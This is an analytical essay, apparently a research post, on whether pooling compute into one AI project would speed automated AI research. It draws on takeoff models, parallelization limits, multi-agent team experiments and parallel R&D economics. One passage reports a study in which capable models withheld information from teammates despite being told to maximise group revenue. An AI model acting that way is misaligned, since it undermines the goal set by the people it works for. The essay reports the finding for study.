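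Pooling chips immediately gives a project more copies of its AI researchers, but the value of those copies depends on the share of research tasks AI can do. Suppose a project's AI systems supply ten times as much labour as its people, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.61, as in the paper. If AI can do half the tasks, quadrupling the AI labour multiplies research capacity by only 1.2, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, it multiplies capacity by 3.2. We calculated these figures from the paper's equations, without subtracting any loss from duplicated work. They suggest that extra copies could become much more valuable as AI takes over the last human tasks.

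Greater capability isn't enough on its own either. When AI systems learn to do more tasks but the number of copies stays the same, each task gets fewer copies. A pooled project has an advantage because it can use its compute both to train a more capable model and to run more copies of it. Four projects that shared every algorithm would have as many copies between them, but of a less capable model, and extra copies wouldn't help with tasks that the model can't do.

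Tadepalli's estimates suggest that efficiency is scarcer than capability. He measures each by how many times it doubles when accumulated research doubles, and finds 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. Efficiency had the lower value in 80% of his simulations. If these estimates are right, models learn to do new research tasks quickly, but the supply of automated labour may lag behind. More chips would provide some of that labour directly.

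### When progress feeds itself

More chips make research faster, but whether it then keeps getting faster on the same chips depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. The AI Futures Model represents this with a parameter $\beta$, whose median is 0.315. To make software ten times as efficient, a project must multiply its accumulated research by $10^{0.315}$, or about 2.1. The better software gives it $10^{0.248}$, or about 1.8, times as much research effort. Since 1.8 is less than 2.1, each doubling of research speed takes about 20% longer than the last.

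Progress accelerates by itself when $m$ is greater than $\beta$. In the December version, this happened in 38% of simulations with Lifland's parameters, counting only improvements in taste and ignoring the eventual limits to intelligence. In 17%, the acceleration was at least as fast as in *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the same group.

Cunningham and colleagues state the condition more generally. Acceleration sustains itself if the elasticity of new improvements with respect to the present level of technology, summed over all feedback loops, exceeds 1. In the AI Futures Model, existing software affects new improvements directly with an elasticity of $1-\beta$ and through better AI researchers with an elasticity of $m$, so the condition is again $m > \beta$. Automating all AI research does not guarantee that this condition holds, because ideas could get harder to find faster than the automated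 researchers improve.

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to calculate how far the present loop is from that point. They find that to reach it, a one-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The figure has been about 9% since companies began using coding agents, although it has been rising. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put the chance of acceleration after full automation at about 60%. Tadepalli's simulations give 49%. The three groups use different models and some of the same data, so their rough agreement that acceleration may or may not happen is not strong evidence for a probability near one half.

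The condition has a surprising relation to pooling. With a constant stock of chips and no shared findings, the AI Futures equations imply

$$\frac{dS}{dt} \propto C^{k+m}\,S^{1-\beta+m}.$$

If we move the terms in $S$ to the left side of the equation and integrate over time, the left side depends only on the starting point and the target. The time to reach a given software level is therefore proportional to $C^{-(k+m)}$. At an elasticity of 0.90, a project with a quarter of the compute takes about 3.5 times as long to reach the same level, whether progress is accelerating or slowing down.

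The gap on a given date does depend on how $m$ compares with $\beta$. Suppose a large project's software starts out improving tenfold a year, while the growth rate of a quarter-sized project's software is 3.5 times lower. If $m$ is 0.067 below $\beta$, as at the December medians, then after two years the large project's software is about 16 times as efficient as its rival's, and its advantage in growth rate has fallen from 3.5 to 2.9. If $m$ is 0.067 above $\beta$, the software is about 62 times as efficient after two years, and the advantage in growth rate has risen to 4.6. In this model, a compute advantage compounds, in the sense that the leader pulls away at an increasing relative rate, only when $m$ exceeds $\beta$. At the December medians the leader still pulls away, but a little less quickly each year.

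### From compute ratios to months

These calculations held the stock of chips constant, but it is growing fast. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes this growth in a model of labs racing for a commercial prize. Part of the model describes how quickly one lab gets from automated coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Progress is proportional to research compute raised to the power $\varepsilon$, which Gan assumes to be 0.5, multiplied by a term for how much the current AI helps. That term grows tenfold over the period, but the elasticity $\varepsilon$ stays constant, so automation speeds up research without making it more sensitive to compute.

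A lab at full speed takes $T_0 = 18$ months, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. If compute grows at a rate $g$, a lab with a fraction $c$ of the full-speed research compute takes

$$T(c) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon g}\,\ln\!\left[1 + c^{-\varepsilon}\left(e^{\varepsilon g T_0}-1\right)\right].$$

In Gan's baseline, compute doubles every six months. Gan calculates that halving research compute delays the endpoint from 18 to 22.1 months. By the same formula, quartering it would delay the endpoint to about 26.6 months. Gan was considering a lab that uses fewer of its own chips for research, but the formula applies equally to a lab that has fewer chips. If nothing leaks, pooling four equal projects would therefore bring the endpoint forward by about 8.6 months.

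With a constant stock of chips, the quarter-sized project would take 36 months, because it would work at half the larger project's speed. Growth in compute shortens this time because the smaller project does its later research with many more chips. After 18 months it has done half of the research. By then its compute has grown eightfold and its research capacity, at an elasticity of 0.5, has grown about 2.8-fold, so it completes the other half in less than nine months.

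The gap in capability just before the end is very large, even though the delay is only 8.6 months. The table shows how projects with different amounts of compute progress on Gan's capability index, where 0 is automated coding and 1 is AI that surpasses human scientists. Except for the first two finishing dates, we calculated the numbers from his equations.

| | Full compute | Half | Quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
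| Capability after 6 months | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| After 12 months | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| After 18 months | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Month in which the project finishes | 18 | 22.1 | 26.6 |

At the start, the full-sized project moves twice as fast as the quarter-sized one. After a year it moves three times as fast, because it also has a better AI helping with the research. When it finishes, it moves 11 times as fast. The lead can compound even if the elasticity is constant, because the elasticity compares two projects at the same level of technology, and on any given date after the start they are at different levels.

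Gan assumes the compounding in his model. He sets research productivity to rise tenfold over the period, even after accounting for ideas becoming harder to find. In the AI Futures Model, at median parameter values, better software doesn't improve research taste fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Whether a lead compounds or slowly weakens depends in large part on this assumption about research productivity.

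The smaller project's delay has an upper limit when every project's compute grows at the same rate. If compute doubles every six months, a project with a quarter of the leader's compute will have as much in a year as the leader has today. Even if it had made no research progress by then, it could repeat the leader's progress from that point, so its delay can't exceed 12 months, however high the elasticity. In general, the limit is the time compute takes to grow by the ratio of the leader's compute to the smaller project's.

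Slower growth in compute makes the limit much looser. Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and eventually slows to 1.25-fold a year. The next table applies Gan's formula at those rates to a quarter-sized project, assuming the full-sized one takes 18 months in every case. It compares Gan's elasticity of 0.5 with the 0.90 that the AI Futures medians imply.

| Growth in compute | Delay at elasticity 0.5 | Delay at elasticity 0.90 | Upper limit |
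|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | 8.6 months | 10.9 months | 12 months |
| 2.6-fold a year | 10.4 months | 14.4 months | 17 months |
| 1.25-fold a year | 15.4 months | 29.8 months | 75 months |
| None | 18 months | 44.7 months | None |

When compute grows fourfold a year, raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.90 adds only about two months to the delay, because the smaller project also benefits more from growth in its own compute. When compute grows slowly, the same rise nearly doubles the delay. So if growth in the supply of chips, power or money slows, pooling compute would save much more time.

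A very fast takeoff would also leave little time for compute to grow. If the full-sized project needed only three months, a quarter-sized one would need 5.6 months at an elasticity of 0.5 and 7.9 at 0.90, even with compute growing fourfold a year. The delay is shorter in months than in the 18-month case, but the smaller project takes about two or two and a half times as long as the full-sized one, compared with about one and a half times in the 18-month case.

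The record so far is consistent with compute ratios limiting leads, but it doesn't test the formula closely. Lifland now thinks the forecasters should have expected a close race between American companies, because none had most of the compute. He attributes OpenAI's early lead mainly to its head start in using much more compute than the others. The AI Futures Project estimates, without much confidence, that China has about 12% of AI compute, and puts its best models about seven months behind. If American companies had most of the rest, they would have about seven times as much as China, and with compute doubling every six months, the upper limit on their lead would be about 17 months. The estimated gap is well below that, but the limit assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader.

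### What slows the leader down

A leader reaches the difficult ideas first. Cleaning duplicated text out of the training data, or correcting the balance between model size and data, works only once, and each further gain tends to take more research. The parameter $\beta$ measures this increase in difficulty. The AI Futures forecasters inferred it from the history of the field, so it reflects human researchers' work on the problems of those years. If automated researchers open up new lines of work with easy gains of their own, the leader could keep its advantage for longer than the estimate suggests.

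There is also a limit to how efficient software can become. Davidson and Houlden estimate that after AI systems have fully automated AI research, software could still become between $10^{6}$ and $10^{16}$ times as efficient. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, and at that rate this would be six to 16 years of progress. The lower part of the range rests on a comparison with how efficiently people learn, and much of the rest is guesswork. Davidson and Houlden assume that the returns to research decline steadily as software approaches the limit, so an acceleration eventually turns into a slowdown. A leader that reaches the limit first can't improve its software further, and the others catch up in software. The leader would still have more chips, so it could run larger models and more of them.

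New findings also have to go into a model before that model can do better research. The August version of the AI Futures Model simulates the leading project's training run for this reason, and this change made its projected takeoff somewhat slower. Compounding therefore happens one model at a time. A pooled project could use its extra chips to shorten each training run instead of training a larger model, as long as it could spread the run efficiently over more chips. It might then need three or four weeks to train a model that would take a project a quarter of its size three months.

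Cunningham and colleagues point out that data could also run short. If the best new training data came from people using AI products, for example, quadrupling the number of chips would not quadruple the data. The loop could therefore sustain acceleration at one stage but be too weak to do so a few months later.

Followers have an advantage because they know which capabilities are possible and often roughly how the leader achieved them. Under Gan's formula, a quarter-sized project's delay would fall from 8.6 months to 4.8 if this knowledge saved it a quarter of the research it needs. If it saved half, the project would lag the leader only by the time findings take to reach it.

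MIRI estimates that the training compute needed to catch up falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. This suggests that the advantage is large, but its exact size is doubtful. A commenter objected that the method's individual results ranged from a factor of about 1.2 to over 19,000 a year, and went far higher when the model Grok 4 was included.

However, this advantage matters less for the choice between pooling and splitting compute than it does for a race. If a nation splits its compute among four equal projects, none of them has a larger domestic project to copy. Knowing the target would speed up the nation's leading project only if a foreign project were ahead.

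## Do AI researchers avoid the costs of large teams?

Many of the calculations so far assume that a project can find useful work for every researcher its chips can run. Human organisations often can't find useful work for extra people. The best-known statement of the problem is Brooks's law, which holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, proposed it in *The Mythical Man-Month* in 1975 and gave three causes. Newcomers need training, which takes time from the people already doing the work. Communication grows faster than the team. If everyone has to deal with everyone else, $n$ people have $n(n-1)/2$ channels between them, which is 45 for ten people and 499,500 for a thousand. And some tasks can't be divided, so extra people don't finish them sooner.

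Together these produce the parallelization penalty, the loss from adding research effort in parallel instead of in sequence. The AI Futures Model's exponent of 0.5 on parallel labour reflects this penalty among human coders. If copies of an AI model work together better than people do, that exponent is too low, and a pooled project would gain more from its extra researchers than the model predicts.

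### Brooks's three causes when the workers are copies

New copies of an AI researcher need almost no training when they join a project. A new copy of a model has the same weights (the numbers that its training produced) as the others, so it has all their skills. It can also start with the same context, the text a model works from, including the project's code and its logs of past experiments. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that copying replaces years of education and onboarding. Copying would also make mergers much quicker. The staffs of four merged companies might need months to learn one another's code, but the new project could start its own AI researchers on the acquired chips as soon as it had access to them.

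Communication is harder to judge, because Brooks's formula counts possible channels and a team doesn't have to use them all. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of one to 32 AI agents build web applications, such as an online shop and a library system, and counted the tokens (fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) they used. Tokens per agent were lowest in teams of around eight and rose in larger teams. Token counts don't measure software quality, so this doesn't show that teams of eight built the best software.

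Wu and colleagues then tried an arrangement that Brooks had recommended, in which specialists deal mainly with a coordinator. The number of channels then grows in proportion to the team, so a thousand workers need about a thousand. In their tests, the coordinated team completed 85.7% of the required functions, compared with 82.0% for Claude Code, a single coding agent. The team used about the same number of tokens but took a third longer, so it offered little benefit for applications this small.

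A coordinator can also read only a limited amount. If each can follow ten workers, a million workers need about 111,000 coordinators in six layers, and each layer passes up only a summary of what it received. Copies can avoid some of this by working from a shared record. When Anthropic had parallel agents build a C compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), each agent claimed a task by writing its name into a file in a shared repository, according to course slides from UT Austin. Agents can look there to see what the others are doing without asking.

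This works only if the agents record what they know. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%, although both were told to maximise the group's revenue. Several capable models withheld information they could have shared at no loss to themselves. Small incentives to share largely fixed the problem, so a developer that trains its own AI researchers could probably train them to share. Still, copies of the same model won't necessarily cooperate.

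Indivisible tasks remain indivisible whoever does them. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies a rule from computer design, Amdahl's law, to scientific progress. If a fraction $f$ of a job can go $S$ times faster and the rest can't speed up at all, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-f+f/S}.$$

We can use the same formula for a job that $S$ workers share. If 1% of the job is indivisible, no number of workers can make it more than 100 times as fast. With 250,000 workers it would be 99.96 times as fast, and with a million it would be 99.99 times as fast. The extra workers would matter only if the indivisible part were tiny. If it were one millionth of the job, 250,000 workers would make the job about 200,000 times as fast, and a million would make it about 500,000 times as fast.

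Amdahl's law describes how much sooner extra workers can finish a given job. A research project has many jobs, and more workers can take on more of them at once. How much that helps depends on whether there are enough separate, useful jobs and whether someone can fit the results together.

### Trammell's ceiling

Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, builds these limits into a model of technological progress. Growth models usually assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. He finds this implausible and gives the example of a robot factory where engineers are trying to produce robots faster or more cheaply. However many engineers join, they won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

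At any time, then, there is a ceiling on how much research effort a project can use. It depends on what Trammell calls parallelization technology, the means of dividing work, coordinating it and recombining the results. Useful effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the effort available ($R$) or the ceiling ($P$):

$$R_{\text{useful}} = \min(R, P).$$

Better tools increase the number of workers who can usefully work at once. An accurate simulator of the production line would let the engineers test many changes at the same time. Similarly, in the compiler project, if a program built from many files fails, agents can compile most of the files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a few with the new one to narrow down which files cause the trouble. Different agents can then fix different files. According to the UT Austin slides, this method can miss some failures because two files may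 each work alone but fail in combination, and finding such pairs takes a further kind of search.

Trammell identifies two bottlenecks in AI research. One is the serial depth of experiments. More chips allow more experiments at once but can't speed up the chain of steps within each one. That takes something like faster chips. The other is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results and combine their work. Trammell expects the move from human to AI researchers to bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together, for the same reasons that copies are easy to train. After that, increasing the number further becomes a research problem.

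He then considers what happens once AI systems do all the research, under conditions where the usual models predict ever faster progress. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the ceiling never matters and the usual prediction holds. If it improves faster than technology in general but more slowly than research effort grows, progress still accelerates, though less sharply. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. Trammell doesn't say which case is most likely. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit in the past, but that is weak evidence about a period in which their number grows a thousandfold.

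He also mentions an advantage of AI researchers unrelated to the ceiling. AI models presumably won't leave a leading lab to start a competitor, whereas people can, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. Some growth models suggest that this would help technology develop considerably faster. It would also make a pooled project easier to hold together. An employer who fears departures has a reason to limit what each person knows, which slows work inside the project, and that reason mostly disappears with AI researchers.

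### From a quarter of a million researchers to a million

The benefit of pooling depends mainly on where the ceiling lies relative to the number of researchers a smaller project could run alone. Suppose a nation's chips can support a million AI researchers, or 250,000 in each of four equal projects. That total is low compared with Chan and colleagues' estimate of at least millions at a single developer. The table assumes that the ceiling depends only on technology and is the same for every project.

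| Most researchers a project can use | Researchers in use at each of four projects | In use at a pooled project | Gain from pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | None |
| 250,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 | None |
| 500,000 | 250,000 | 500,000 | 2× |
| 1,000,000 or more | 250,000 | 1,000,000 | 4× |

So even if the ceiling is far above the size of any current research staff, a pooled project could still have no use for its extra researchers. If coordination technology keeps pace with the number of copies, as in the first of Trammell's cases, pooling still makes the useful workforce four times as large.

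But extra chips have other uses, so the effect on research speed is smaller than the table suggests. If $\lambda$ replaces the AI Futures Model's exponent of 0.5 on parallel labour, the compute elasticity for chips and coders together becomes $0.65s + \lambda(1-s)$, where $s$ is the weight on experiment compute. The next table shows how much faster a merger of four equal projects would be than each of the four as $\lambda$ falls. It uses $s = 0.65$, which roughly fits the forecasters' estimates for today, and $s = 0.79$, which their equations imply after a hundredfold rise in effective labour. For simplicity, it holds each value of $s$ constant during the merger.

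| Exponent on extra researchers | Speed-up with today's weight | Speed-up once labour is plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (AI Futures Model) | 2.3× | 2.4× |
| 0.3 | 2.1× | 2.2× |
| 0 (ceiling reached) | 1.8× | 2.0× |

Even if the extra researchers added nothing, then, the merged project would be about twice as fast as each of the four original projects, because it would have four times the compute for experiments. It could be slightly faster if it didn't run the researchers it can't use. Suppose each original project spends a fifth of its chips on 250,000 AI researchers, and that more researchers would add nothing. The merged project would need only a twentieth of its chips to run the same number. Ignoring training, it would have 4.75 times the experiment compute of each original project, and would be about 2.2 times as fast instead of 2.0.

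If progress is also limited by how many experiments must run one after another, much of this gain disappears. A project that already runs every experiment worth running this month has to wait for the results, and more chips wouldn't help it much. It could still train a larger model, and most of its remaining advantage in research speed would be the factor of about 1.4 from that model's better judgement.

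The pooled project would also reach a fixed ceiling slightly earlier than the separate ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that on current trends, the number of AI researchers that the available chips can support would grow about 25-fold a year, if developers used all improvements in training to reduce the compute needed to run models. At that rate, each of the four small projects would reach a million researchers about five months after the pooled one. The forecast also assumes that research effort grows in line with the number of researchers, which Trammell disputes.

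It also matters whether the ceiling applies to each project or to the whole field. If it comes from the difficulty of coordinating people or machines under a single plan, four projects with a ceiling of 100,000 researchers each could use 400,000 in total. A pooled project could do the same by running four teams with separate plans. But if each useful step in the field depends on the one before, researchers would have to wait for the earlier step under either arrangement.

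### What happens when teams of agents grow

No published experiment has used anywhere near a quarter of a million agents. Several have tested much smaller teams, and the results depend heavily on the task.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of small team. In one, the agents worked alone and a program joined their answers. In the other three, they reported to a coordinator, debated with one another, or did both. The experiment covered 260 combinations of team, task and model, using six sets of tasks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same tools and total compute budget.

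Teams did best on financial analysis. One agent could read company filings while another followed regulatory news and a third looked at operations, and a coordinator combined their findings. This raised the average score from 0.349 to 0.631, a gain of 80.8%. On planning tasks set in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see. Because each step depended on the one before, dividing the work only added messages between the agents.

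Across all the tasks, the average effect of using a team was close to zero (−0.3%). Teams tended to help only where a single agent succeeded less than about 45% of the time. Kim and colleagues later published a version of the study as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. If the pattern in that title persists, better AI researchers will gain less from working in teams on any given task, though they may move on to harder tasks.

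The cost of talking rose steeply. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns, or rounds of reasoning and response, to

$$T = 2.72\,(n+0.5)^{1.724},$$

which predicts 157 turns for a team of ten, where a single agent took 7.2. This is weak evidence about large teams. The curve rests on averages for five arrangements with no more than four agents, and the arrangements that used more agents also required more discussion. In a separate test with up to nine agents, one Google model did best in a team of seven.

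The equal budgets also limit what we can learn from the study about pooling. When Kim and colleagues added an agent, each of the others got less computation. A pooled project adds chips along with agents, so no agent has to get less computation.

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the budget grow with the number of agents, up to 100. They chose 12 long tasks that a program can score, including speeding up code for AI chips and writing a mathematical proof that a computer can check. Each agent ran a fairly small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, for 12 hours. The agents worked alone, in teams of ten that shared a forum, or, on four tasks, in a single team of up to 100.

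Working together helped agents, but teams could be too large. On a machine-learning task that involved classifying the points in a network, a team of ten scored 79.0 on average, while the best of ten separate agents scored 69.1. On all four tasks with very large teams, the score fell as the team grew from 64 to 100 agents, and ten separate teams of ten beat the single team of 100 by 8% to 30%. On two of those four tasks, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents working alone.

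Wang and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. If a team of $k$ agents has an average score $\mu_k$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_k$, the best result that a budget of $B$ agents can be expected to produce is roughly

$$\mu_k + \sigma_k\sqrt{2\ln(B/k)}.$$

A bigger team may have a higher average score, but it leaves fewer teams to choose the best from. A single team of 100 makes only one attempt. Each extra attempt also adds less than the one before. By the formula, going from one team to four raises the expected best score by about one standard deviation, while going from 250,000 agents to a million, in teams of ten, would raise it by only about 0.3. Those agent counts are far outside the range Wang and colleagues tested, and a real project would spread a million researchers over many problems instead of setting them all the same one.

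These results are a weaker argument for splitting compute among rival projects than they first appear. The ten teams shared nothing, like rival projects, but one organisation ran them all. In a longer programme, it could give the winning solution to every team before the next round began, whereas rivals who kept their solutions secret would each have to continue from their own.

Adding a coordinator doesn't necessarily help a team of AI agents. When Wang and colleagues put one agent in charge of assigning the work in each team of ten, the teams did worse than those that had only the forum. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) reports a somewhat different result. Its research agents have specialised roles and a leading agent. On tasks such as speeding up code for AI chips, combining roles with shared experience produced code that was 1.9% to 27.5% faster than independent work did. Sharing experience without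 the roles did worse than the combination in all seven comparisons. How agents share information matters at least as much as whether they share it, and there is room for better ways to run agents in parallel.

Agents also have difficulty when they edit the same code. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together performed worse than one alone. *Claim Plane* (2026) tested a rule that made each of two agents reserve the parts of the code it meant to change before it started writing. The rule more than doubled the share of pairs that succeeded, but it did so by making nearly all of them take turns, even when their changes wouldn't have conflicted. This gave up most of the benefit of working in parallel. A looser version of the rule allowed more parallel work but wrongly blocked changes in more than half of the runs.

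Experiments that don't touch one another's code are much easier to run side by side. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, built a research agent at Meta whose workers each have their own chip and never wait for one another. With eight chips, the agent ran about eight times as many experiments as with one. Its results improved much more slowly than the number of experiments grew. On a set of 30 machine-learning competitions, tripling the running time from 24 to 72 hours raised the agent's average rank from the 81.5th percentile to the 83.1st, though it is also harder to move up near the top.

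Trammell proposes a more direct test: give ever larger groups of agents a fixed time to work on one well-defined problem, such as training a small language model called NanoGPT more efficiently. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two coding agents that worked on part of this problem for two weeks. They made about 10,000 training runs and cut the number of steps needed from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930, or 2%. People had already worked hard on this problem, so the gain may be small mainly because there was little left to find. Prime Intellect was also trying to set a record, not to measure how progress depends on the number of agents. Measuring that would take many such experiments with different numbers of agents, which would be fairly cheap by the standards of a leading lab.

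### Faster researchers or more of them

An AI company can also get more work out of its AI researchers by running each one faster. The smaller, slower company that Greenblatt and Lifland imagined is part of a longer thought experiment, which helps to separate the effect of speed from the effect of team size. It compares three companies, each with 10 million chip-years of compute in total.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
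|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | All at today's median | Like today's leading companies | All among the world's best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved, and that AutomatedCorp would make progress around 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

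Very little of that advantage comes from the number of researchers, because adding researchers incurs a parallelization penalty that thinking 50 times as fast avoids. In the argument, the exponent for this penalty is 0.7 for the increase from 800 to 4,000 people and only 0.3 for the increase from 4,000 to 200,000. Fifty times the staff therefore multiplies labour by $50^{0.3}$, or about 3.2, hardly more than the 3.1 that SlowCorp would gain from five times the staff.

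Pooling chips gives a project more researchers, but it doesn't obviously make them faster. In the example, a researcher running at 50 times human speed needs about ten chips, and the company uses a fifth of its 10 million chips to run about 200,000 of them. A project with a quarter of the chips could run 50,000 at the same speed. Pooling the chips of four such projects would quadruple the number of researchers, but with an exponent of 0.3 this gives only 1.5 times the labour. Automation could therefore speed up research enormously, mostly through faster thinking, while adding little to a large project's advantage over a small one.

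The thought experiment leaves out how long experiments take to run. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore the fact that a company with 50 years could run a training job for five of them. A real automated company would have to wait for its experiments, and a one-day experiment would seem to take 50 days to researchers who think 50 times as fast. A pooled project could shorten each experiment by spreading it over more chips, as it could with training runs, but only until the steps that have to happen in order take up most of the time.

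According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), there is particularly likely to be a minimum time in which one generation of AI can produce the next. Growth would speed up as automation shortened the generations, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once they reached that minimum. If a pooled project and its smaller rivals all reached it, extra chips could make each generation better but not make it arrive sooner.

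Current AI systems may not benefit from extra time as much as the thought experiment supposes. On the network task, Wang and colleagues found that letting one agent work for 12 hours instead of six raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents working together for six hours, at the same cost, scored 5.4 points more than a single agent. An agent that gains almost nothing from a second six hours wouldn't gain much from thinking twice as fast. This was a small model on one task, and people clearly benefit from having a year instead of a week. But until AI researchers can make steady progress over long periods, a project may get more from additional copies than from faster ones, at least while its teams are small.

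A project could also use its chips to make each AI researcher more capable. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat tens of thousands of people, who voted on each move after four world-class players had suggested options. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites the game as an example of how greater ability can be worth more than a vast number of people. A project that already had as many researchers as it could usefully run would have good reason to use its remaining chips to train better ones. Four separate projects in the same position would too, but each could use only its own quarter of the chips for the training run.

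## Do separate projects explore more ideas?

Researchers often can't tell in advance which of several approaches will work. A pooled project that puts all its compute behind one approach may choose badly. Four separate projects might try four approaches and find a better one, though each would have only a quarter of the chips. Economists began to analyse this trade-off in the 1950s, in studies of how the US Air Force should develop new weapons.

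### The cost of a second prototype

Richard Nelson, who had worked on those studies at the RAND Corporation, published his analysis in 1961. Scherer (2011) describes its main example in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. The Air Force wants a new fighter and has several possible designs. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor and takes another $100 million and 50 months to finish.

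Suppose the Air Force builds $n$ prototypes at once and finishes only the best design. All of them turn out poor with probability $0.6^n$, so the expected cost in millions of dollars and the expected time in months are

$$\text{cost} = 10n + 50 + 50 \times 0.6^n, \qquad \text{time} = 40 + 30 \times 0.6^n.$$

| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
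| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months |

With two prototypes, development is faster and cheaper than with one. The second costs $10 million but saves $12 million on average, because the Air Force is less likely to have to finish a poor design. Further prototypes save more time but increase the total cost. If each month of delay costs the Air Force $1 million, three prototypes are best.

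*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, an earlier RAND memorandum (Nelson, 1959), argues that parallel projects are most suitable when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Some AI research fits this description well. For example, small experiments can test a new way of cleaning training data before a project uses it in a frontier training run. Ideas whose value appears only in near-frontier models fit badly, because a prototype costs almost as much as the finished model.

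The saving comes from dropping the poor designs, so it matters who owns the projects. If four rival companies each built a prototype, kept the results secret and went on to finish their fighters, the first would still arrive after 43.9 months on average, as in the table's last row, but together they would spend $360 million instead of $96.5 million. Nelson used his analysis to warn against dismissing independent and competitive efforts as wasteful. The arithmetic supports trying several approaches, but this works best when one body can see all the prototypes and cancel most of them, as the Air Force could when it paid for competing designs.

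Scherer objects that Nelson ignored the cheaper method of testing the designs one after another. If the Air Force tests a second design only when the first is poor, and a third only when the second is poor, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million. But the expected time rises to 65.7 months, so a nation that cares mainly about speed would still prefer to test the designs at the same time.

Mixing the two methods can also save money. In another of Scherer's examples, each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and the planner wants a 95% chance that at least one succeeds within six rounds. The cheapest plan makes 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17 attempts in successive rounds, stopping as soon as one works. Rivals who don't reveal their failures can't follow this plan together, because none of them knows when to stop or what remains to try.

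These figures assume that one design's result gives no information about the next. If the results of two prototypes have a correlation of $r$, the probability that both are poor rises from 0.36 to $0.36 + 0.24r$, and the expected cost becomes $88 + 12r$ million dollars. Above a correlation of about 0.17, the second prototype costs more than it saves. At that correlation it still cuts the expected time from 58 months to 52, but two very similar designs are hardly better than one.

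### The best of four

Few approaches to AI research are simply good or poor, so we need a version of the argument for results that vary by degree. Suppose each approach's result follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and every pair of results has the same correlation $\rho$. We can split each result into a part that all the approaches share and a part of its own. The shared part raises or lowers every result equally, so choosing the best one gains only from the separate parts. The expected best of $n$ results is

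$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;c_n,$$

where $c_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four and 2.51 for a hundred. With four approaches and a correlation of 0.2, the best is on average $0.92\sigma$ above the mean. With a correlation of 0.8, it is only $0.46\sigma$ above.

Splitting the compute also slows each project, because each approach gets only a quarter of it. To compare this loss with the gain, let the result be the logarithm of a project's speed. Cutting compute to a quarter lowers the result by $\varepsilon \ln 4$, which is 0.90 at an elasticity of 0.65. Four approaches at a correlation of 0.2 make up for the loss if $0.92\sigma$ exceeds 0.90, so $\sigma$ has to be at least 0.98. This means an approach one standard deviation better than average would have to be about 2.7 times as fast as an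 average one.

The table gives this break-even ratio for several elasticities. It compares four projects that share nothing with each other to a pooled project that picks one approach blindly and sticks to it.

| Compute elasticity | Break-even ratio, correlation 0.2 | Break-even ratio, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| 0.65 | 2.7 | 7.1 |
| 0.90 | 3.9 | 15 |

The last row uses the elasticity that the AI Futures Project's December 2025 medians imply once AI systems choose the experiments. If automation raises the elasticity that far, splitting the chips among approaches is worthwhile only if the approaches differ much more in quality.

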